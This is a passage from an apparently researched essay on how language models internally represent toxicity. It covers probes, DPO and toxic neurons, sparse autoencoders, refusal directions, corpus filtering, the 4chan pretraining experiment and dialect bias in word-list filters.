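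DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic vectors fired less strongly because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the regions where the toxic neurons respond. Because DPO had bypassed the toxic vectors instead of removing them, multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten raised the score to 0.458, slightly above its value before DPO.

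In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee (2024), showed that this explanation was incomplete. They ran each original model with the activations of chosen neurons set to their post-DPO values. If DPO works by making toxic neurons less active, changing only those neurons should reproduce most of its effect. The table gives average toxicity scores from Detoxify, so the GPT-2 figures aren't comparable with the Perspective scores above.

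| Model | Original | Probe direction subtracted | DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons closest to the probe direction account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and about 3% in Llama. The rest comes from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. A little over half of these shifts move the residual stream away from the toxicity direction and the others move it closer, so the net reduction is small. The four groups in the last column contain neurons that contribute to the reduction, including many that point away from toxicity and fire more after DPO. Changing all four groups reduces toxicity more than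 DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral and achieves most of DPO's reduction in the other two models, but it makes the text somewhat worse.

The experiment with seven neurons still shows that amplifying them is enough to bring toxic text back, but it doesn't show that DPO removed that text by quieting them.

Newer evidence suggests that the internal distinction survives preference training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used DPO on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, and then trained new probes on the resulting models. They measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that a random toxic response scores higher than a random non-toxic one (0.5 is guessing). When they used a text classifier to choose the preferred responses, the rate of toxic responses fell from 0.23 to 0.11 and the new probes reached 0.77. When they used a single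 probe instead, the rate fell to 0.14 and the new probes reached 0.93. They ran each method once and warn that the results are noisy, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.93 may not mean much. In both cases, however, new probes could still distinguish toxic from non-toxic responses much better than chance, even though the model produced far fewer toxic ones.

### No single place and no single direction

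The toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues list are in layers 12 to 19 of 24. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) compares activations on toxic and non-toxic text and finds the largest differences earlier, in MLP layers 1 to 5 of Qwen-2.5. It also finds them in the early attention layers of TinyLlama. The paper concludes that toxicity is hard to localise because the pattern varies between models and components.

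Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measurements. Lee and colleagues compared every vector with a probe from the last layer, and Yang and colleagues note that changes measured against such a probe grow with depth. If the toxicity direction changes from layer to layer, a last-layer probe will miss much of what happens in the early layers.

The direction that represents toxicity seems to change across a model's layers. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained separate probes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring layers had moderately similar directions, but most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees). The later layers agreed more with one another. They conclude that the representation rotates across layers and that one shared direction can't describe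 it.

Two probes can, however, point in different directions without any rotation. Wehner and Fritz trained several probes for the same layer, each on a different set of 500 responses, and these also had low cosine similarity to one another. If many directions classify the examples about equally well, the one a probe learns depends on chance. But chance alone wouldn't make neighbouring layers more alike, so some rotation is likely. Training several probes on each layer would show how much.

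*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) finds several distinct toxic directions in GPT-2, some of which recur across layers. The directions from layers 13 and 14 promote mostly swear words. Those from the last two layers promote single letters and words like "and" and "the", so a direction can separate toxic from non-toxic text without promoting anything recognisably toxic.

### Features learned without labels

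Probes require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few of them for any one text. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *x̂*. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give the usual loss:

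$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the feature strengths, so it penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

In the two-activation example, the autoencoder could rebuild a text at (4, 3) from one feature for listed words with strength 4 and one for attacks with strength 3, for a total of 7. If it also had a feature pointing along (0.8, 0.6), it could use that feature alone with strength 5. So when slurs and attacks often occur together, the loss favours a feature for the combination, even without any information that the combination is toxic.

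A *transcoder* applies the same idea to an MLP's computation, using a small number of active features to predict what the MLP will add to the residual stream. Researchers can then trace which features influenced which later ones and draw the result as a graph.

### Recognising toxicity and choosing the next word

Such graphs usually explain why a model predicted a particular token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses them to explain a probe score instead. One of its examples is a harassment report that contains a toxic quotation and continues with "The platform...". The model may predict a harmless word such as "removed", and a graph for that word wouldn't explain how the model represented the toxic quotation.

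They computed a difference-of-means direction for Gemma-2-2B from ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with politer rewrites. The two classes were the same size, so its accuracy of 90% at layer 22 compares with 50% for guessing. For each of 50 prompts they then built one graph for the probe score and one for the next token, and removed different sets of features:

| Features removed | Number (approx.) | Toxicity score afterwards | Next token changed |
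|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the graph for the probe | 190 | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only in the graph for the next token | 347 | 101.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 166 | 36.5 | 38% |

Removing the features specific to the probe cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing the next token for any prompt. Removing the features specific to the output changed the next token for every prompt but barely changed the score. These two interventions gave the same pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores are much smaller. This is good evidence that a model can represent toxicity internally even when it doesn't appear in the next token.

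Palit and colleagues also say that recognising a concept and generating text use circuits that don't overlap. The last row of their results makes that hard to accept, because removing the shared features lowered the score by more than removing the probe-specific ones, even though there are fewer shared features. The zero in the second row is partly a result of how they selected those features, which were the ones left after they set aside those that mattered most for the next token. A change in the model's internal score might also still affect its text several words later.

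Their other finding is more relevant to the quoted slur. The researchers tried to predict how far each prompt would fall from the probe's cut-off, using only a list of the features present. For toxicity this worked well at every layer (the rank correlation reached 0.86 at layer 10), and two features from the first layer contributed most to the predictions. One activates on language that demeans people's intelligence or sanity, and the other on strong swear words and slurs. Each was present in about half of the prompts, and the predicted score shifted by more than 17 points when either was active.

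Features in the first layer carry little information about context. If a harassment report quotes a slur, the slur feature will probably fire and raise the probe's score, regardless of who is speaking or why. A moderation tool that used this score could flag the victim's report along with the abuse.

It remains unclear whether the error comes from the model or the probe. The model may rely on the words themselves, which would fit Llama-3's errors on quoted hate. Or later layers may detect that the slur is quoted and encode this in a direction that the probe doesn't measure, as in the two-activation example. Retraining the probe would fix the error only in the second case.

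The choice of data makes it more likely that the probe is at least partly responsible. Palit and colleagues say that ParaDetox isolates the intent to harm because both sentences in a pair are about the same topic. But the easiest way to make a rude sentence polite is to replace the rude words, and then those words are what distinguish the two sentences. To separate intent from vocabulary, a dataset would also need pairs in which the speaker uses the same slur in different ways.

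### Whose notion does a probe find?

A general objection to probes is that training one searches for whatever combination of activations best predicts the labels, whether or not the model itself uses that combination. A probe trained on Jigsaw comments may therefore recover the Jigsaw raters' notion of toxicity rather than the model's.

Suppose two teams label the same comments, and only one of them counts friendly insults in African American English as toxic. If the model's activations contain enough information about dialect and about insults, both teams can train an accurate probe on the same model, but the probes will disagree about these insults. At most one probe can match the model's own criterion for toxicity, and high accuracy doesn't show which, if either, does.

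The labels used to train a probe may come from a classifier rather than directly from people. Wehner and Fritz had their model respond to toxic comments and labelled the responses with a classifier from the makers of Detoxify. Their probes learned to predict that classifier's labels, which reflect the judgements of the people who rated its training data.

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, so a feature that fired on abuse would suggest that the model itself distinguishes abuse from other text. But an autoencoder produces thousands of unnamed features, and deciding which ones are about toxicity still requires human or machine judgement. Li and colleagues, who used features to improve toxicity detection among other tasks, left that decision to another language model, such as GPT-4o-mini.

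Feature names can also be wrong, because people usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. The feature that Palit and colleagues describe as firing on swear words and slurs was also present in 87 of 100 prompts from film reviews, and fired about equally on positive and negative ones. Film reviews contain few slurs, so the description must be incomplete.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found a similar problem in Qwen3-1.7B. The texts that most activated one feature suggested that it represented disclaimers about being an AI. When they amplified it moderately, the model stopped making these disclaimers and began to write like a contemplative philosopher, though only some of the samples were fully coherent. A name based on what activates a feature may therefore not describe what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen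 also cite benchmarks in which simpler methods steered models better than autoencoder features did.

The other, better reply to the objection is that a Jigsaw probe's direction affects what a model writes, which a mere summary of the raters' opinions needn't do. Subtracting the direction made all four models that Yang and colleagues tested write less toxic text.

But it shows less than it seems to, partly because Yang and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, trained the probe on Jigsaw comments and scored the output with a classifier also trained on Jigsaw data. A direction that captured only Jigsaw's notion of toxicity would do well on these tests. The intervention is also rather close to banning words. The probe direction promotes mostly swear words, and both teams subtracted it from the last layer, just before the model outputs a token. That makes swear words less likely even if the model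 doesn't use the direction to classify a text as toxic.

Steering can also lower a toxicity score by damaging the text, since a classifier may rate gibberish as non-toxic. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen warn that the usual checks, which look for loops and very short outputs, failed to flag some texts with only a third of the normal variety of words. They recommend comparing a feature with random directions that disturb the activations by the same amount. In their own comparison, suppressing three chosen features together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The choice of direction clearly mattered, but the random directions also reduced the variety of words by about a third.

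### Harmfulness and refusal

A more direct causal test would change the model's judgment, not just the text it writes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on harmful requests in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, to find out whether a chatbot that declines a request has recognised it as harmful or has only learned to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models, in which a fixed piece of formatting separates the user's request from the answer. They compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the formatting. The informative cases were harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the request, the activations for these cases mostly clustered with those for other requests of the same harmfulness, so a model had often represented a harmless question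 as harmless before refusing it. At the end of the formatting, they clustered with those for other requests that had received the same response.

The researchers then took a difference of means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. They followed a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answers no. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No". If both directions only made the model refuse, they should have had the same effect.

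A chatbot's refusal to repeat a slur is poor evidence that it represents the text as toxic. Refusals are also easier to change than the internal signal of harmfulness behind them. Zhao and colleagues found that this signal had hardly changed in models further trained to accept harmful requests.

Harmfulness and toxicity are different properties. A polite request for help poisoning someone is harmful but not rude, while friends can insult each other without doing harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, so a result for dangerous instructions may not apply to abusive language. Like the toxicity studies, they derived their directions from labelled datasets, but they checked the harmfulness direction against the model's own answer, whereas the toxicity studies used an outside classifier.

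The same check would work for toxicity. Researchers could steer a model along a Jigsaw direction and ask it to judge the toxicity of a harassment report that quotes a slur and of a polite claim that a group is subhuman. They could also compute a second direction from the model's own verdicts on such texts. If the two directions separated the texts differently, anyone tracing the Jigsaw direction back to training documents would be looking for the origins of the raters' notion of toxicity rather than the model's.

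## What it means for the notion to come from the training data

Once researchers have decided which notion they want to trace, the statement that it "comes from the training data" can still mean any of these:

1. *Presence.* The training corpus contains toxic text.
2. *Correlation.* Models' notions of toxicity vary with what their corpora contain.
3. *Counterfactual dependence.* The model would have a different notion if it had trained on a different corpus.

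Presence is the easiest to establish but the weakest evidence. Nearly every web corpus contains some abuse, but that doesn't show that models learn what toxicity is from it, since the same corpora also contain unrelated text such as recipes. Correlation is better evidence, although two corpora usually differ in many ways at once. Only counterfactual dependence shows what would happen if a developer changed the data, but it is the most expensive to test because it requires training the model again.

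### Toxic text in GPT-2's corpus

Gehman and colleagues looked for toxic text in the corpus OpenAI used for GPT-2, which consists of about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They used Perspective to score the documents in this corpus and in an open copy that other people had made by a similar method. In OpenAI's corpus, 4.3% of the documents (roughly 340,000) scored 0.5 or higher, compared with 2.1% (roughly 170,000) in the copy. OpenAI's corpus had the higher share even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities.

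Only the open copy came with web addresses, so the researchers looked for documents that appear in both corpora and found at least 2.3 million. Reddit users had shared at least 63,000 of these in communities that Reddit banned or restricted. GPT-2 was trained on at least 40,000 documents from the restricted community r/The_Donald and 4,000 from the banned r/WhiteRights. These counts are minimums because the records of who shared what are incomplete.

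The percentages depend heavily on how people count. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) also used Perspective with a cut-off of 0.5, and their filter removed 24% of C4, a widely used corpus of web pages. They had switched off C4's usual banned-word filter, which explains some of the difference. Documents that Perspective rated highly toxic were also about 2.5 times as long as the average, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents.

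A count of toxic documents also doesn't show what they contain. Gehman and colleagues print several GPT-2 training documents, including one that scored 0.84 for toxicity. It repeats sexist insults about Melania Trump while complaining that the left tolerates misogyny against conservative women. The audit counts it as one toxic document, but it contains both abuse and an objection to abuse, and a model could learn different things from each.

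### Abuse without reactions, reactions without abuse

Researchers could train two models on the same large body of ordinary text, but add different material to each corpus. The first corpus would also include abusive posts, with every reply deleted. The second would include moderators' rules, complaints and apologies that describe abuse but never repeat it. Which model would learn to tell toxic text from acceptable text?

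The model trained on abusive posts would learn which words and styles go together, because recognising an abusive post makes the next insult easier to predict. Its activations would probably separate abuse from recipes, just as they would separate poems from recipes, but nothing in this corpus marks abuse as objectionable. The model would also have little reason to distinguish a friendly insult from a hostile one, since the difference often shows only in how the other person replies.

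The model trained on rules and complaints would learn what people object to and what they call it. It could probably recognise a polite claim that some group is subhuman, because forum rules describe such claims. It would also have seen many harassment reports and no sign that anyone objects to the reports themselves. But it would fail to recognise a slur it had never encountered.

My guess would be that a model learns the line mostly from reactions and learns from abuse what the line applies to. If that's right, the question of how much each contributes has no single answer. Suppose researchers train four models and measure how often their verdicts match people's (the numbers are invented):

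| | No reactions | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| **No abusive posts** | 60% | 70% |
| **Abusive posts** | 65% | 85% |

Write *f*(*D*) for the accuracy of a model trained on corpus *D*. The effect of adding some text *S* is then:

$$\Delta(S \mid D) = f(D \cup S) - f(D)$$

Adding abusive posts raises accuracy by 5 points in a corpus without reactions and by 15 in a corpus with them. Both are correct measurements of what abusive posts contribute. A worse problem arises if either ingredient is enough by itself, so that every model scores 85% except the one trained with neither. Removing just the abusive posts or just the reactions from the full corpus would then leave accuracy unchanged, and someone who tried only those two removals would wrongly conclude that the notion came from neither.

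Perspective filters come closest to testing the first half of this, which is to delete the abuse and keep the reactions to it. They remove abusive posts but probably keep much of the calm writing about abuse, such as a forum's rules, although a cut-off as strict as the one Welbl and colleagues used probably removes a good deal of that too. Recognition dropped only slightly after filtering, as one would expect if a model can learn most of the distinction without much open abuse. Neither Welbl and colleagues nor Longpre and colleagues tested the other half, which would be to delete the reactions and keep the abuse. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) didn't test it either, because it added posts from a discussion forum, where abuse and reactions to it appear together.

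Two other experiments kept the text the same and changed only what surrounds it. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that inserts a label such as "This is a toxic post" before text in the pretraining corpus. When they prompted the resulting model for a non-toxic post, its continuations of ToxiGen prompts scored 19.0 out of 100 for toxicity, compared with 41.4 for a model trained without labels. On RealToxicityPrompts, the labels barely reduced toxicity (30.1 with labels, 31.2 without).

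In the other experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. When the training prompt asked for a mean reply, the model later wrote less harassing text, and a strongly worded request worked better than a mild one. So the effect of training on an abusive reply can depend on the text that precedes it. But both experiments measured what the models wrote, not how they distinguished toxic text from other text.

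### How often a model meets a concept

Some correlational evidence links toxic output to training data. GPT-1, which was trained on books, produced at least one toxic continuation for 60% of the non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 48% for GPT-2, which was trained on web pages. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the high level of toxic text in GPT-1's corpus may be responsible. This is plausible, but novels differ from web pages in many ways besides toxicity, and a model that has mostly seen novels may write more angry dialogue.

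Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied a more general correlation between how often facts appear in the training data and how a model represents them. For each relation they studied, such as the one between a musician and an instrument, they fitted a linear formula that turns the model's representation of the subject ("Miles Davis") into its representation of the answer ("trumpet"). They then used the formula to edit the subject's representation to try to make the model give a different answer, such as "guitar". The share of edits that work measures how well the formula captures what the model does.

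This share correlated strongly (0.82) with how often subject and answer occurred together in the training text. More than 90% of edits worked once the average pair in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for a model with 7 billion weights, 2,000 times for another with 6 billion, and 4,000 times for one with 1 billion. It didn't matter whether the pairs appeared early or late in training.

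If toxicity worked the same way, researchers could predict from a corpus whether a model will have a clear toxicity direction. But Merullo and colleagues only counted what was in the data and didn't change it, so they can't rule out that frequently mentioned facts are easier to learn for other reasons. There is also nothing obvious to count for toxicity, because no particular word is the answer to a rude comment in the way that "Paris" is the answer to "the capital of France". Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for later work.

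In one of their exceptions, the 7-billion-weight model gave the correct constellation for a star 84% of the time, yet only 44% of the edits worked. A star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. A model can therefore answer correctly using information that a linear method captures badly, so a weak toxicity probe wouldn't prove that the model has no notion of toxicity.

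Merullo and colleagues also made predictions in the other direction, using measurements of one model's representations to estimate how often words had appeared in another model's corpus. Of these estimates, 65% were within a factor of ten of the true frequency, compared with 31% when guessing the average frequency. Some were much further off, including one for a constellation that was wrong by a factor of 346. Again, they did not count anything like toxicity.

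### Taking toxic text out

Counterfactual evidence is easiest to get about what a model writes, because researchers can train an existing model a little further instead of starting again. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 documents. On non-toxic prompts, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.48 to 0.23 when the documents were non-toxic, and rose to 0.77 when they were toxic. These results show that the data changed what GPT-2 wrote, but not whether it changed what GPT-2 would call toxic.

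Longpre and colleagues tested recognition as well, and trained their models from scratch. Each model had 1.5 billion weights, and most of the toxicity filters removed documents above some Perspective score. One "inverse" filter removed the least toxic documents instead. After pretraining, they trained each model further on labelled examples from three collections: Social Bias Frames, ToxiGen and DynaHate, which contains examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. They then measured how well the model identified toxic text in each. The changes in these results for C4 are relative to the unfiltered corpus:

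| Documents removed from C4 | Data left | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Any with a word from a banned list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation and made the model about 5% worse at identifying toxic text. Welbl and colleagues found much the same pattern.

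The results behind the average varied widely between test sets. With the strictest filter, the score fell from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest part of DynaHate. Perhaps ToxiGen's labelled examples, unlike DynaHate's, were enough to make up for what the model had missed in pretraining.

I wouldn't put much weight on the smaller changes. Longpre and colleagues trained each model once, and they report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test. The 5% drop is too large for this difference to explain, since it is about the same with either baseline.

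The loss of text from filtering probably isn't the main reason recognition weakens here, though it could have that effect by itself. When the researchers filtered C4 for quality, keeping text that resembles Wikipedia and books, they removed more than half the corpus, yet toxicity identification improved by 1.8%.

They also removed whole sources from the Pile, a collection of 22 kinds of text. Removing the books lowered toxicity identification by 1.3%, and removing the pages that Reddit users had linked to lowered it by 1.5%. Each makes up about 7% of the Pile. Removing general web pages, which make up 27%, lowered it only slightly more, by 1.9%. Removing a small group of chat logs, emails, subtitles and posts from Hacker News made no real difference. That group may still have contributed something, since the remaining web pages may contain the same kinds of argument and make up for its loss.

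Because the models were given labelled examples, the scores measure how readily each model could pick up the annotators' criterion, which isn't quite the model's own notion. But all the models got the same examples, so any real difference between them must come from pretraining.

### Adding 4chan

Li and colleagues did the reverse and added toxic text to a corpus. They built on Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO leaves a model's toxic vectors in place. They reasoned that if post-training can't remove a model's representation of toxicity, it may be better to make that representation clearer so that other methods can suppress it.

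The researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 24 layers, on the same amount of C4 text each time. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often hateful discussion, in proportions from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. The corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers trained two models on each, starting from different random weights.

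In the test closest to the model's own notion of toxicity, the researchers showed each pretrained model four worked examples and then asked, yes or no, whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text in its training data. Many of the hateful statements in ToxiGen contain no slurs, so a larger vocabulary of insults can't explain much of the gain. But the 4chan posts come from the site's "politically incorrect" board, and ToxiGen is all about groups of people. A model that has seen more hostile talk about such groups may simply be more familiar with the subject.

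The researchers then looked inside the models trained with the least and the most 4chan text. Each layer's attention component has 16 units, called heads, and the researchers trained a separate probe on each head. They used 8,960 ToxiGen texts with human ratings and held back a fifth for testing. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained with 4chan text (p = 0.0002).

The difference was small, between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points. One point on the held-back texts is about 18 more correct answers out of nearly 1,800. Li and colleagues care more about the best heads than about the average, and the 4chan model had more heads with high accuracy. The p-value provides limited reassurance, because the heads of one model aren't independent and the comparison uses only two training runs per mixture.

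They also trained a probe on Jigsaw comments and listed the 50 tokens closest to its direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model without 4chan and 11 for the model with it, but these counts are so low that the difference could easily be chance. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", probably because 4chan users abuse Jewish people. This looks like the error in Google's classifier, which had learned to treat words for a group as a sign of toxicity. The list for the model without 4chan includes "Gay", so 4chan didn't create the problem. A direction can therefore become better at predicting toxicity labels while also moving closer to the names of groups, which nobody would endorse as a sign of toxicity.

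### Steering the 4chan models

Without steering, more 4chan text in the training data made the models' writing more toxic. When steered by shifting the activations of the 30 most useful heads, the models instead became less toxic as the share of 4chan rose to 10%. Above 10%, their toxicity increased again but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan.

These are the results for 0% and 10%, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better:

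| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen prompts, the 10% model is less toxic with weak steering than the other model is with strong steering. Weak steering also does much less damage to its general language ability than strong steering does to the other model's.

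On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model shows no advantage when rows with a similar loss are compared. This comparison is fairer because the same steering setting raises the 10% model's loss more. The 10% model scores 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the model without 4chan scores 13.3 at a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. The results on the two tests probably differ because the probes used to find good heads were trained on ToxiGen, so the steering suits ToxiGen best.

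The benefit extends beyond steering to DPO, where the 10% model scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts and the model without 4chan scored 29.7. After ordinary training on good responses, the scores were much closer, at 25.8 and 28.0.

### Why more toxic text might give a clearer direction

Li and colleagues explain their results with an idea called *superposition*. A model has to represent more features than it has activations, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. They define the *entanglement* of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

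$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each *v* is a vector of length 1, so the value runs from 0, when *v* is perpendicular to all the others, to 1, when it lies on the same line as another feature.

If three features in a plane are evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 10 degrees apart and the third is roughly perpendicular to both, the third has an entanglement of about 0.09 and the close pair have 0.98. So one feature can have a direction almost to itself, but the other two are then more entangled.

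Entanglement matters for steering because changing one feature also changes those that overlap with it. Subtracting 5 units of toxicity also lowers a harmless feature by 4 units if their overlap is 0.8, but by only 0.5 units if it is 0.1.

There is a limit to how well *N* features can fit into *M* dimensions. According to a result called the Welch bound, the largest entanglement must be at least:

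$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

For the three features in a plane this is √(1/4), or 0.5, which the even spacing achieves. The researchers' toy model had 12 features in 4 dimensions:

$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11 \times 4}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{44}} \approx 0.43$$

(They treat 0.43 as the minimum for the average entanglement too. This doesn't follow automatically from a bound on the largest one, but nothing important depends on it.)

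The toy model was a tiny network trained on sequences of four symbols. Three random processes produced the sequences, each with its own rules for which symbol comes next, and a feature was a combination of a process and the latest symbol. The researchers made one process rarer than the other two and trained ten networks for each level of rarity. The rare process's features were highly entangled. As that process's share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards that of the other features, about 0.8.

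By analogy, a model that sees little toxic text may represent toxicity along the same direction as something more common. Training on more toxic text would then make toxicity's direction more separate, and steering along it would do less harm to the model's other behavior.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. Nobody has a list of all the features in Olmo-1B, so they inferred lower entanglement there from better probes. A probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with other features, as long as those features rarely cause errors. The loss figures don't support the hypothesis well either. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.28 in the model without 4chan and by 0.61 in the 10% model, where a less entangled direction should have caused less damage. The same steering setting may push activations further in one model than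 in the other. That would make the comparison unfair, but it would also mean that the steering results can't confirm the hypothesis.

### What the 4chan experiment changed

The 4chan experiment gives fairly good evidence that a model's notion of toxicity depends counterfactually on its training data. The researchers changed the corpus, and this changed the models' toxicity judgments, probe results and generated text. It is much less clear which property of the added text caused these changes.

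4chan posts differ from C4 pages in many ways besides toxicity. They are informal, conversational, full of slang and often about politics. The models with more 4chan text also trained on more text in total. The researchers didn't include a comparison that added the same amount of discussion from a polite forum, which would have separated toxicity from these other differences. Longpre and colleagues cite an audit that found a significant amount of hate speech in C4 even after filtering, so the "0%" model was also trained on some toxic text.

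All the measures also depend on outside judgements, either from the people who rated the ToxiGen and Jigsaw texts or from Perspective. When Li and colleagues say that toxic data gives a model a better concept of toxicity, "better" means closer to those judgements.

The 4chan study also claims to give a "definitive answer" on whether developers should filter toxic data. That claim is too strong for an experiment with one forum, one small model and two runs per mixture. A brief search found no repeat of the experiment with a larger model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which argues against filtering web text in general, cites the claim about toxic data as related work. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological weapons gave lasting protection against a model acquiring that knowledge, and discusses why filtering doesn't work as well for toxicity.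 It tentatively suggests that a model may need to understand a harmful behaviour to resist it, whereas a model lacks dangerous knowledge if it never saw it. This explanation fits the 4chan results, but it is speculative.

Size could change the result in either direction, because Li and colleagues increased the amount of toxic text and its share of the corpus together. If features compete for space, the result may depend on the share. But Merullo and colleagues found thresholds in the number of examples, and larger models needed fewer. If toxicity also depends on a count, a large corpus may already contain more than enough toxic text. In a corpus of 2 trillion tokens that was 2% toxic, a filter that caught nine-tenths of the toxic text would leave about 4 billion tokens of it, compared with about 2 billion in the mixture that worked best for steering.

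## Criteria that people add through filters, labels and preferences

Anyone who filters toxic text out of a corpus must first decide what counts as toxic or adopt someone else's criteria. People's decisions also shape a model's notion of toxicity when raters label comments, when developers train a model to write less toxic text, and when post-training rewards some answers over others.

The sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" is a useful test of all four. In African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans, "his ass" can mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses the sentence as an example of a phrase that AAE speakers understand as non-toxic. Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 95% at the time, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday".

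### Deleting pages by word list

C4, the web corpus used to train T5, started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its filter deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad" words. The list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false alarm there removes one suggestion, but in a corpus it removes a whole page. If a list includes "ass", the filter deletes even a page that uses the word harmlessly, including any reply showing that nobody minded.

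*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the list. The list removes about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents average roughly 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the rule removes long pages more often.

The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics, so the list could easily have removed a clinical text about sexual abuse. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than those with any other identity terms the researchers checked. In a sample of deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36% respectively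 were neither offensive nor sexual. Those are high error rates, but most of these deletions were correct, at least if the aim was to remove sexual content.

The list removed 42% of the documents in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English (the variety associated with White Americans). Dodge and colleagues assigned dialects using software trained on tweets and census data to associate words with demographic groups.

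The 42% may overstate the list's effect on Black writers. Sap and colleagues name "ass", which is on the list, as a marker of AAE, so a page can count as AAE partly because it contains a listed word. The list also isn't the main reason C4 has so little AAE. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that it would make up about 0.11% without the list. Roughly one page in a thousand is AAE in either version, so a model trained on either would have few chances to learn that the example sentence is ordinary.

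### Filtering with a model's own predictions

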